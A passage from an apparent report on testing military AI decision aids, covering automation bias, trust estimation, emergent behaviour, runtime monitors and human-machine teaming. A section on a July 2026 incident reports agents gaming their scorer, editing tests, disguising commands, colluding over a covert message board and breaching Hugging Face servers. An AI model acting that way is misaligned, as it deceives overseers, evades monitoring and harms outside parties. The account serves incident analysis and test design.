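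However, the curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the system properly. A rate of 25% could therefore reflect more bias or more justified correction, and only separate scores for switching and holding would distinguish the two. A supplementary analysis offers some support for the researchers' interpretation. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the accuracy of answer changes rose with AI background, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

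Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They also analysed responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18% of the time, compared with an estimated 8% for the cadets. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public.

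The cadets seem to have been better at resisting bad advice, and the true difference may be larger than these figures suggest. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they probably had more right answers to abandon in the test rounds. But the experiment cannot show that military training was the reason. The cadets took part three years later, when AI was far more familiar, and they came from one country instead of nine. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

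The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report similar rates for the public (45.1%) and the cadets (44.4%), and conclude that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. They say they limited this analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the reported total of 1,592 rounds suggests that they also included rounds in which it agreed. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, including agreements. If so, the 45% includes people who were right, learned that the AI agreed and kept their answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude agreements because keeping an answer the AI agrees with is not aversion.

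### How the test can distort the result

Analysts who answer before seeing the system's label may behave differently from those who see the clip and label together. Answering first makes them study the clip, which can leave them better prepared to spot a bad label, and it gives them an answer to defend. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a study where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and found no clear difference in accuracy. But Guo and colleagues found that the best attainable results differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy may not mean similar use of the advice.

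The standard test, in which people answer before they see the aid's label, can understate over-reliance. To correct for this, testers can add a second group that sees the label at once and a third that works unaided on the same clips, then compare the groups on the clips the aid gets wrong. Suppose the unaided group gets 75% of these right, the group that answers first ends at 30%, and the group that sees the label at once ends at 20%. The standard test has then understated over-reliance. It doesn't have this problem if analysts will also answer first on the job. The comparison gives results only for groups, because testers don't know what each person in the second group would have answered alone.

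Planted errors cause a different distortion, because people who see many errors become suspicious. Testers often add them because holding scores can only be measured when the advice is wrong. The model used by Schemmer and colleagues was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that eight of its verdicts were wrong. An ordinary sample would have contained about two. Participants got no feedback during the main task, but the wrong verdicts may still have made some of them wary. Reluctance to switch also reduces accuracy less in such a test than in real use. Accepting every verdict would have scored 50% in the test, but about 86% on ordinary reviews.

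A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Testers should therefore keep the error rate at the level expected in service and pool results from many sessions to collect enough errors. If there isn't time for that, they can plant extra errors and have a smaller group work at the realistic rate, with some of the same planted clips, to measure how much suspicion the extra errors cause. Planted errors should come from the aid's own past failures, because rejecting an obviously wrong label, such as "civilian" on a tank, shows little about whether an analyst relies on the aid when they should.

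Reliance also changes as people gain experience, and a session average hides the change. The analyst who held in 12 of 30 cases might have held in nine of the first 15 and three of the last 15, a fall in the holding score from 0.60 to 0.20 within a day. The average of 0.40 would then overstate how well the analyst will resist bad labels next week. Testers should report the scores for each block of clips and repeat the test after weeks of use. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time. Testers should also randomise the order of the clips. In the aircraft experiments the harder rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue could explain part of any apparent effect of difficulty.

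Participants in these studies also had little at stake. Those in the hotel-review experiment earned 12 cents for each right answer, and the cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey, whatever their answers. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, for example in an email to their boss rather than in judging the mood of a tweet. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, who had no professional interest in the outcome.

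No test can reproduce the stakes of a real strike, but testers can recruit the analysts who will do the job and give their decisions consequences within an exercise. For example, if an analyst accepts a "military" label on a bus, the exercise unit attacks the bus, and the analyst must explain the decision at the debriefing. Testers can also vary the pressure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) does this for judgements of fake reviews, using the same two scores. If the scores hardly change between low and high pressure, the artificial setting is less of a concern.

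Finally, if a test shows everyone the advice, testers cannot tell who would have turned the system off. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not dismiss the adviser, so someone who kept their first answer might have distrusted the AI or been sure of the answer. For the video aid, testers can make the labels available on request and record who asks for them, when, and who stops asking after a bad error. Switching the aid off over woodland may be good judgement, but an analyst who never turns it on gets no benefit from it.

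Participants in the aircraft experiment also could not make errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has raised no alert. To observe these errors, testers need clips containing vehicles that the aid has left unlabelled.

### Estimating trust during use

Even a well-designed test covers only a few days, so some researchers want to estimate trust continuously while people work. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this for hiring, financial and legal tasks. It calculates two numbers between 0 and 1 and compares them.

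The first estimates how trustworthy the system is. Each piece of evidence divides a total weight of 1 among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". After combining the evidence, the software adds half of the undecided weight to the trustworthy weight to get the estimate. Combined weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, give 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The second estimates the user's trust, mostly from whether the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's outputs and partly from the user's ratings. Here the software adds belief to a task-dependent share of the uncertainty. With a belief of 0.7, an uncertainty of 0.2 and a share of one half, the estimate is 0.8. The gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it exceeds a threshold set by the designers, the software reports over-trust, warns the user and prompts the language model to respond differently.

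Over 15 sessions and 144 recorded steps, the prototype followed changes in the two estimates, but Ding and colleagues also found faults in their design. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. With the video aid, this would mean starting from 80% everywhere, so an analyst whose trust was also 0.8 would show no gap, even over woodland. The thresholds also failed to make the software react sooner when the risk was higher, as they were supposed to.

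The remedies did not match the problem either. The software responded to over-trust by prompting the model to explain itself, but the gap narrowed in all six cases where it corrected an answer instead. Six cases without a comparison group are weak evidence that corrections work better, but they fit the experiments in which explanations made people more willing to follow a system, whether it was right or wrong. *Adjust for Trust* instead proposes using explanations to support the AI's advice only when the user's trust is low.

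A more basic difficulty is that the software infers trust mostly from acceptance. If an analyst stopped checking labels to keep up with a second drone, the software would record more trust, and the warning would only take up more of the analyst's time. The estimate of trustworthiness is no more reliable, because in this prototype it depends on judgements about the evidence that an observer enters, not on measurements of the chatbot's answers.

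The unit could measure reliance on the video aid more simply and directly by occasionally showing the analyst clips whose true labels it already knows. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. If one clip in 100 carried a planted wrong label and the analyst handled 120 clips an hour, an eight-hour shift would include nine or ten such checks. After a month of 20 shifts, the unit would have nearly 200, enough to detect a substantial fall in the analyst's ability to catch wrong labels. The unit would have to use old footage for the planted clips, keep them apart from any real decision, and have the software reveal each one as soon as the analyst had answered, so that the test did not put a false target in front of a commander.

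## Emergent behaviour: looking for what nobody specified

A planted wrong label tests for a failure that testers already have in mind. Systems also fail in ways that nobody thought to plant.

Some behaviour emerges only when parts interact. Designers may or may not expect it, and either way it may be desirable or undesirable, which gives four combinations.

| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
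| Expected | Two analysts watch overlapping video and catch errors that either would miss alone, as planned | Uber and Volvo expected their radars to interfere with each other, so Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking |
| Unexpected | Analysts notice that the aid's label flickers when branches hide part of a vehicle, and use the flicker to find vehicles under trees | Developers retrain the aid on labels that analysts accepted, including wrong ones, and the aid repeats those errors more confidently |

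Emergent behaviour needs testing even when it is welcome. If the next version of the aid stops the flicker, the analysts will lose a method they have come to depend on, and the developers may never learn that the method existed.

Engineers can find a defect by testing one part against its own specification, as when the aid crashes on a certain video format. Emergent behaviour can appear even when every part meets its specification. The boundary isn't sharp, because someone can always argue that the specification should have covered the case. The distinction is still useful because a defect goes back to whoever built the part, whereas nobody may be responsible for an emergent behaviour unless the programme has put someone in charge of the combination.

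Researchers who study large language models use "emergent" differently. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition compares models with each other and doesn't involve users or other systems. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these apparent jumps come from how the models are scored. If a model must get ten symbols in a row right, raising its accuracy per symbol from 70% to 95% raises its score from about 3% to about 60%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden new ability.

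### Where it comes from

Emergent behaviour can also come from the parts of a single system. In one hypothetical case, the video aid also steers the drone's camera towards vehicles it labels military. Fast camera movement makes the video link compress the picture more heavily, and the compression flips the label to civilian. The camera swings away, the picture clears and the label flips back. The camera never settles, even though the model, the link and the steering all work as specified.

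Systems that nobody planned to connect can interact in a similar way. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale on Amazon for over $23 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so they doubled roughly every three rounds. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed.

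Users also put systems to uses that nobody intended. The CDAO's 2024 framework on human factors gives the example of a cautious threat detector that crews turn into a target finder. Suppose the detector flags 95% of real threats and 20% of harmless vehicles, and that 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are threats. It will flag 19 threats and 196 harmless vehicles. A crew that wants to stay safe may well accept a detour or a second look for each false alarm. But if the crew uses the same output to find targets to attack, 91% of the vehicles on its list will be harmless.

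Finally, users' habits change. Suppose the video aid's developers estimate its accuracy from the labels analysts correct. The aid is wrong 20% of the time and analysts at first catch half of the errors, so the developers measure an error rate of 10%. A year later the analysts have grown used to the aid and catch only a quarter. The developers now measure 5% and conclude that the aid has improved, though it is still wrong 20% of the time.

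### Adding parts one at a time

The most orderly way to find interactions is to test the model alone, then add one component at a time, repeating the same tests each time, until the whole system is running with its users. In simulated flights, for example, the aid might score 80% alone, 79% with the video link and 71% after the engineers also add camera steering. The testers then remove the link and keep the steering. If the score returns to 80%, the drop comes from the combination of the link and the steering.

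This method shows where an interaction arises, which makes it easier to fix. But the work grows quickly. Ten components form 45 pairs, and changing one component can alter its interactions with the other nine. Testers also cannot add components they do not know about. They may have no access to another organisation's drones, and a user who joins the test for an afternoon will not yet have developed habits.

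### Free play with a rule for surprises

A scripted test prevents users from doing anything its author did not think of. In a free-play test, the testers give crews a goal, such as finding a convoy before dark, and let them choose the method. Before the test, the developers and testers list the ways they expect crews to use the system. During the test, observers record every use, workaround or unexplained output not on the list.

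The team also needs to decide in advance how it will follow up what the observers record. Otherwise, under pressure, it can easily pursue the surprises that look simple to fix and dismiss the rest as quirks of particular crews. One workable rule is to investigate anything that could affect safety and anything that two crews do independently. A named person has a week to reproduce the behaviour. If they succeed, the testers turn it into a scripted test for every later version. If not, the testers keep the record and compare it with later reports.

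Free play is probably the best chance of catching the target finder before fielding, because a crew that has to find a convoy will try every tool it has. It is unlikely to reveal rare events, and a two-day exercise cannot show a habit that takes months to form. Crews may also avoid forbidden shortcuts when they know observers are present.

### Automated search for failures

Software can look for failures in a simulator much faster than people can. A typical search has five steps.

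1. Testers choose the conditions to vary, such as altitude, haze, sun angle, vehicle speed, traffic and link quality.
2. They define a score for how close a run came to failure, for example how far the camera strayed from the vehicle it was following.
3. The software runs a few hundred random combinations and keeps the ones that came closest to failure.
4. It changes those combinations slightly, runs them again, and repeats the process until it finds failures or runs out of time.
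5. Testers repeat the failures with real equipment, because some will come from errors in the simulator.

Six conditions with ten values each make a million combinations. A search of 2,000 runs covers only 0.2% of them but concentrates on the troublesome ones. The Department of Defense includes automated outlier search and boundary testing among the methods in its companion guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would cover the video aid only if the aid steered the drone or its camera.

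The search relies on near misses lying close to failures. With a brittle model they may not, and the search then does little better than picking combinations at random. It also finds only the kind of failure that the score measures, and only interactions that the simulator includes. Few simulators include crews using the system in new ways. Because the search favours conditions likely to cause failures, 40 failures in 2,000 runs do not mean that the system will fail 2% of the time in service. To estimate that rate, testers need a random sample of the conditions the system will meet.

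### Monitoring after fielding

Rare events and slow changes in users' habits may appear only in service. To find them, the organisation has to record inputs, outputs, users' decisions and software versions, and compare them over time. One sign of such a change would be crews opening the threat detector while they plan attacks. For the video aid, the unit could check a random sample of labels against the truth every month. This would show developers when corrections have fallen because analysts stopped making them, rather than because the aid improved.

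Monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the Department of Defense therefore requires a demonstration that developers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Finding the cause can also be hard without the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that current AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A draft European code of practice called for root-cause analysis of serious incidents, but at the time the EU had not described how to do this or what information to use.

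### Runtime assurance and its own interactions

Testers will not find every failure in advance, so some designers add runtime assurance, a monitor that switches to a simpler fallback when the learned model looks unreliable. The Department of Defense suggests that the monitor check whether the system's current state was rare or absent in training, whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output.

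The arrangement depends on how well the monitor works. Suppose the video aid's fallback is a simple shape-matcher that is right on 70% of clips everywhere, and the monitor should switch to it over woodland.

| Monitor | Open ground | Woodland | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, aid alone | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Always chooses correctly | 90% | 70% | 83% |
| Chooses wrongly 10% of the time | 88% | 69% | 82% |
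| Chooses wrongly 25% of the time | 85% | 67.5% | 79% |

A monitor that chooses wrongly a quarter of the time makes the aid worse overall than it was without one. It may still be worth having if errors over woodland do more harm, but testers would need to show that they do.

Testers also have to verify that the fallback performs adequately in the situations that trigger it. The monitor hands over the difficult clips, so an average over all clips is not enough. Switching must be quick and reliable in both directions, and the hardware must have enough power and cooling to run everything at once. If the fallback is a person, the Department of Defense also wants testers to look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

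The department warns that runtime assurance can itself produce emergent behaviour. A drone following a road along the edge of a wood might switch models every second, so that its labels flicker between the two models' answers. The engineers could make the monitor wait five seconds before each switch, but then the labels would be bad for five seconds whenever the drone really entered woodland.

When the fallback is a human, the interaction can involve several drones. Suppose one analyst covers three drones, each producing 120 labels an hour, and the monitor sends only woodland labels for review, at 20 seconds each. On average a third of the labels need review, which takes the analyst 40 minutes per hour. When all three drones are over woodland, the analyst receives 120 minutes of review work per hour. A test with one drone would not reveal this overload, and neither would a test with three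 drones over mixed terrain if they reached woodland at different times.

### What a clean record rules out

If testers run a system 300 times and never see a certain behaviour, the most they can conclude is that it probably happens in fewer than 1% of runs.

If the true rate is p, the chance of not seeing the behaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. The bound is about 1% for 300 runs and one in 10,000 for 30,000 runs.

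A rate just under the bound can still matter. If a force flies 100 sorties a day, a behaviour that occurs in 0.9% of them will appear about once a day. A single occurrence in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the test runs are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Test programmes rarely achieve this because they reuse the same few scenarios, crews and simulators. If a behaviour depends on the crew, 30 runs with one crew reveal much less than one run with each of 30 crews. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per crew and ρ is the correlation between runs by the same crew. For ten crews doing 30 runs each, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 300 runs are then equivalent to about 77 independent runs, which give a bound of 3.9%. If each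 crew always behaves the same way, the 300 runs are equivalent to only ten, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26%.

An error in the simulator affects every run, so extra runs will not reveal it. The bound also does not apply to conditions outside the test. For example, three hundred clean runs in summer are weak evidence about how the system will behave in snow.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest documented case of unwanted emergent behaviour in AI so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI invited an outside team of three to investigate, two from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning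 and collaboration*.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. While looking for ways to cheat, agents given these tasks noticed traces of one another in a shared service for installing software and turned it into a message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

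On 11 July the group began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

The collective effort was emergent in the sense used here, but the cheating was not, because single agents also cheat. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something for the others.

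The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They could not read all the transcripts themselves and left much of the analysis to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though the disguises they saw were all small in scale. The broad outline is more reliable than the exact counts or the account of the agents' motives because it rests on a very large number of messages.

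### Whether single-agent tests could have predicted it

They could have predicted part of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case was a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file. A tester who gave one agent an impossible task would therefore have had a fair chance of seeing it try to cheat. But a test of one agent working alone could not have shown agents sharing work or making sacrifices for each other. Even after the attack, Cotra at first assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers.

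The 3/n bound suggests how large a test would have had to be. Cotra counts four message boards on the shared service. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, which is only a guess within "tens of thousands", about one agent in 5,000 started a board. At that rate, the chance that at least one agent in a test would start a board is 2% with 100 agents, 18% with 1,000 and 98% with 20,000. Agents may be more likely to start boards than this rate suggests, because those that found an existing board had no need to start another. Still, a test with 100 agents could easily have produced no boards, and so could 300 separate single-agent runs. Once the first board existed, the agents' runs were no longer independent, so 1,200 runs were closer to one run of a group of 1,200.

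Testing the isolation would have taken much less work, since two agents, or even two ordinary user accounts, are enough to check whether one can see the other's activity through a shared service. According to Wijk and colleagues, the makers of that service did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate. The service may have worked as specified, and the channel between agents appeared only when OpenAI combined it with an evaluation that depended on keeping the agents separate. Adding components one at a time is meant to expose such interactions, provided someone checks at each step what information the new component makes available to the others.

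OpenAI also had warnings from its own training runs. It traces the message boards to runs that began in May and June, many in environments where it had not enabled communication between agents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* dates their first appearance to more than two months before the attack. According to Axios, OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Monitoring many agents at once had therefore picked up signs that a single-agent test would probably have missed, but nobody acted on them in time.

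It is less clear why the agents cooperated so readily. OpenAI allows agents to delegate work to one another in a fraction of its runs, and they may have carried the habit over to runs where it did not. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. The answers affect how to design a retest. If training reinforced the behaviour, closing the shared service would remove one channel, but the agents would still tend to look for others. Cotra reports that they had already communicated in at least two places on the open internet.

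## Human-machine teaming: what makes a team and how teamwork is measured

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, passed on what they found and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. Most people would call that teamwork, although the group had no human member. When people and machines work together, testers must decide whether they are testing a team or a user with a tool, because a team needs extra measures.

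### Two definitions and five hard cases

The stricter definition comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) count a human and a machine as a team only if they pursue the same goal, both affect the situation and coordinate their actions. A tool takes inputs instead of goals, needs direct instructions and completes only its assigned functions. If a human and a robot search a conflict zone for casualties and each keeps to a fixed half, they are not a team under this definition because they do not coordinate, even though they share a goal and both do useful work.

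In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense instead defines teaming by "interactions beyond established practices for use of a machine as a tool". With this definition, testers don't have to decide whether a machine can have a goal, but what counts as teaming changes as practices become established.

Other definitions are broader. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) defines a human-AI team as people and AI systems whose task requires them to collaborate and coordinate. *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022) requires at least one human and one machine working collaboratively towards common objectives. Neither definition settles the borderline cases, which depend on what counts as collaboration.

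| Case | Same goal | Both affect the situation | Coordinated action | Beyond use as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably | Yes | No | No |
| Lane-keeping assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a small way | Not any more |
| Chess engine giving advice | Yes | No, only the player moves | Hardly | No |
| Detection dog and handler | In effect | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Coding agent working for hours | Yes | Yes | Depends on how people use it | Yes, for now |

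The two definitions classify lane-keeping systems differently. Driver and software both turn the wheel, and the software gives way when the driver steers harder, so the pair seems to meet all three conditions. But by the guidebook's definition, these systems are now ordinary tools because drivers have used them for years. They might have counted as teammates when they first appeared, even though the interaction was the same.

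A machine can also work autonomously with little teamwork. A coding agent that works alone for six hours and then hands over a finished program has coordinated very little with anyone. If a programmer changes other parts of the code during those hours, and the agent adjusts its work and asks about conflicts, the two meet the condition for being a team.

The chess engine is the closest comparison to the video aid, which offers labels that only the analyst acts on. Advice changes what the player knows, and that could count as changing the situation, but then every source of advice would qualify as a teammate. On the narrower reading, where advice alone is not enough, the analyst and the aid are not yet a team, and measures of trust and reliance cover most of their interaction. They would become a team if the aid could search parts of the map itself and exchange them with the analyst.

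### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Some critics reject the word "teammate" whatever the machine can do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should build powerful tools under human control instead of artificial colleagues. Unlike a human colleague, who can object to a bad order and has to answer for mistakes, a machine has only the goals that people gave it and cannot be disciplined. The word may also encourage misplaced trust. An analyst told that the aid is her teammate may expect it to warn her when it is failing or to cover a sector she has neglected, even if it was not designed to do either.

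The reply is that testers use the term "team" only to mark which interactions need measuring. According to the Department of Defense, working in a team barely changes how testers assess the human and the machine individually, but treating them as a team is useful because it draws attention to how they interact. Testers who treated a sector-searching aid as a tool might measure its accuracy and the analyst's workload without recording which sectors the analyst and the aid were each watching.

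That answer works well for a test plan, whose readers can look up the definition, but less well for training courses and sales brochures. When Kahn and colleagues repeated Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often if the adviser was described as well tested, though the same description barely affected the general public. A description alone can change how some people use a system. Neither study tested the word "teammate". A programme could do so by giving two groups of analysts the same aid and calling it a teammate in one group's training and a tool in the other's.

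A survey of specialists suggests that the comparison with human teams is partly valid. Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Quality Model*, asked 50 researchers which properties of effective human teams also suit systems that combine people and AI. The suitable properties included interdependence, competence, purposefulness and initiative. Coaching, rewards and recognition did not fit well because humans and AI differ too much. All 50 researchers work on such systems, so they were probably more open to the comparison than Shneiderman would be.

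Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a different model, in which people who work with autonomous and opaque systems are "handlers", like dog handlers. A dog handler does not need to know how the dog recognises explosives, but has to know when it is tired or distracted, and remains responsible for what it does. Wood concentrates on military uses and argues that the model makes responsibility for a system's actions easier to trace. He accepts that machines differ from animals in many ways and treats the analogy as a starting point. In the long run he wants people to regard such systems as collaborators, an attitude that critics of the word "teammate" fear.

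If an organisation tests each handler with a particular dog, a new dog means a new test. By the same logic, a retrained version of the video aid would need a new test with its analysts. Testing the members separately is also not enough, because a test of the dog's nose alone cannot reveal the influence of the handler's beliefs. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues had 18 handlers search rooms with their dogs. None of the rooms contained a target scent, but the handlers believed that some did, and they reported at least one alert in about 85% of searches.

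The comparison fails on scale because a fault in the video aid affects every unit with the same version, not just one team as a dog's bad habit does. Skilled handling could reduce the harm in each unit, but the organisation would also need to compare records across units to recognise a common fault.

### From a result to its cause

Wojton and colleagues group their measures into capability, interaction and performance. Capability is what the team members bring to the test, such as training or battery life. Interaction is how they work together during the test, and performance is the result. Testers apply these categories to the human, the machine and the team as a whole. If they examine the human analyst's attention and judgement, they should also examine how the machine processes information and reaches decisions.

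Wojton and colleagues show why the headings are useful with the example of a rescue in a collapsed building. A drone locates survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them out and takes them to a human medic. Suppose a badly injured survivor reaches the medic 20 minutes late. The performance record shows only the delay. The interaction log might show that the drone reported every survivor promptly, but that the robot collected them in the order they were reported instead of by severity of injury. Or the robot may have been recharging, which is a capability problem that a faster drone would not solve either.

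The framework lists 25 measures for the team alone, and few programmes could take them all. It also predates any large body of results, since Wojton and colleagues stated in 2021 that human-machine teams had never undergone test and evaluation. In 2024, Leonard Wilkins, one of the contributors, and other colleagues published a fuller version in *Systems Engineering*, and the Department of Defense recommends this version to testers. It makes the team the main unit of analysis and treats measures of individual members as secondary. Programmes still have to quantify the concepts and set their own pass marks.

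Wojton and colleagues argue that testers cannot predict a team's performance from its members, which is a reason to measure interaction as well. Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield simulation partly supports this, although it had no human participants. The results of arrangements that combined human and AI did not fall between those of the cases that the researchers expected to bound them, so averaging the members' results would have been misleading.

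### Perspective, cooperation and resources

The Department of Defense groups its measures of team interaction under headings similar to those of Wojton and colleagues. Its guidebook leaves the exact scoring to the test team, so the scores below are only examples.

| Group | What testers record | A possible score | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perspective | What each member has available or on record, and what is true | Share of needed facts that were correct and available in time | Established for awareness and accuracy, still developing for the team as a whole |
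| Cooperative behaviour | Time, sender and outcome of each handover, override and change of goal | Share of handovers completed, and time during which nobody was in charge | Much research, but little on roles that shift |
| Resources | Workload, power, processing capacity, temperature, and where attention goes | Share of time in which somebody is watching the most important area | Established for each member, barely studied for its effect on the team |

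The Department of Defense defines the team's perspective as the union of what its members know, which can make a team seem better informed than it is. If the aid has a record of a lorry but never shows it to the analyst, the lorry still counts as part of the team's perspective. The department therefore also suggests measuring information coherency, a term it takes from Ma and colleagues (2022). Coherency is high when the information a member needs for its work is readily available and stays predictable and accessible.

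Suppose the analyst needs four facts whenever she takes over a sector: its terrain, the vehicles already found there, the part not yet searched and the age of the last picture. Over 25 handovers she needs 100 facts, and if 82 are on the screen in time, her score is 0.82. When the aid takes a sector back, it needs a record of which part she has searched. If it receives that record in only ten of 25 cases, its score is 0.40. Testers should report both figures, because an average would hide which direction of the exchange failed. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* proposes five teamwork metrics for teams with several humans and robots and tries them out in a case study of spacecraft maintenance. They would need much more work before programmes could adopt them unchanged as a standard.

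Cooperative behaviour includes cohesion, which is difficult to measure in human-machine teams because the measures were developed for human teams. Wojton and colleagues define cohesion partly as staying together to satisfy the members' needs, which means little for a machine. The other part of their definition, remaining united in pursuit of the objective, is easier to measure. For example, a commander might change the priority from a convoy to a missing patrol. If the analyst switches within one minute but the aid keeps searching for lorries for six, the team spends five minutes pursuing different goals.

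Citing earlier research, Wojton and colleagues report that performance first rises and then falls as teammates step in on each other's work more often. The number of overrides alone therefore doesn't show how well a team is working, and testers need to record whether each override corrected an error, caused one or made no difference.

The rule that decides when control changes hands needs testing too. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an hour in which a planner and an AI weigh the military benefit of a strike on air defences against the expected harm to civilians. The AI's authority changes at this rate:

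0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The starting values are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, which give 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority. Maathuis and Cools intend authority to fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but if uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the values suggest, even the maximum would leave the result slightly above zero (0.2675 − 0.25 = 0.0175). The AI would start to lose authority only after trust or shared awareness had also dropped. In the simulation, authority rose cautiously for about 30 minutes, then trust collapsed and the AI abruptly lost its authority. A real planner would suddenly get work back at the most confusing moment. The simulation had no human participants, but it shows that a rule that looks sensible can produce bad handovers.

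Attention is the hardest resource to measure for the team as a whole. Testers can track the analyst's eyes and log where the aid points its camera, then calculate the share of time that at least one of them covers the most important road. Coverage for 48 minutes of an hour gives a score of 80%. However, an analyst can look at a road without noticing a lorry on it, so testers should also compare coverage with the vehicles the team reports.

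### Evidence from simulated rescues

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has studied teamwork in simulated search and rescue. In work published in 2022, Lixiao Huang and colleagues built a damaged building in the video game *Minecraft*, where participants looked for victims. AI agents had to infer each participant's training and predict which type of victim the participant would rescue next, using time-stamped messages about the participants' actions. Human observers watched videos of the same rescues and answered the same questions.

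Overall, the agents made better predictions than the observers. The study reverses the usual test, in which a person predicts what the machine will do. A machine that can anticipate its partner could in principle avoid duplicating the partner's work. However, the comparison was uneven because the agents had an exact log and the observers had only video. Good predictions also don't show that an agent can use them to help.

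Maathuis and Cools describe another search-and-rescue testbed, which paired people with a robot and gave them structured ways to learn from working together. People came to understand the robot better, but the teams did not necessarily perform better. Testers should therefore not treat better shared understanding as a substitute for better performance.

The findings of such experiments are hard to combine. Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues point out in *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* that many developers use their own test plans and measures, so agents are hard to compare with one another. For now, a programme is probably better off comparing versions of its own team under the same conditions than looking for an outside benchmark.

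### A teaming test for the video aid

The Department of Defense asks what happens when a human and an AI-managed sensor watch a large area together. They may share the area or split it, and the split may change, so a person or a machine has to decide when. A test for a more capable video aid could start from these choices. Suppose the aid can now search a sector with its own camera, and the aid and the analyst can offer each other sectors. The map has six sectors, and the aid normally takes open ground while the analyst takes woodland.

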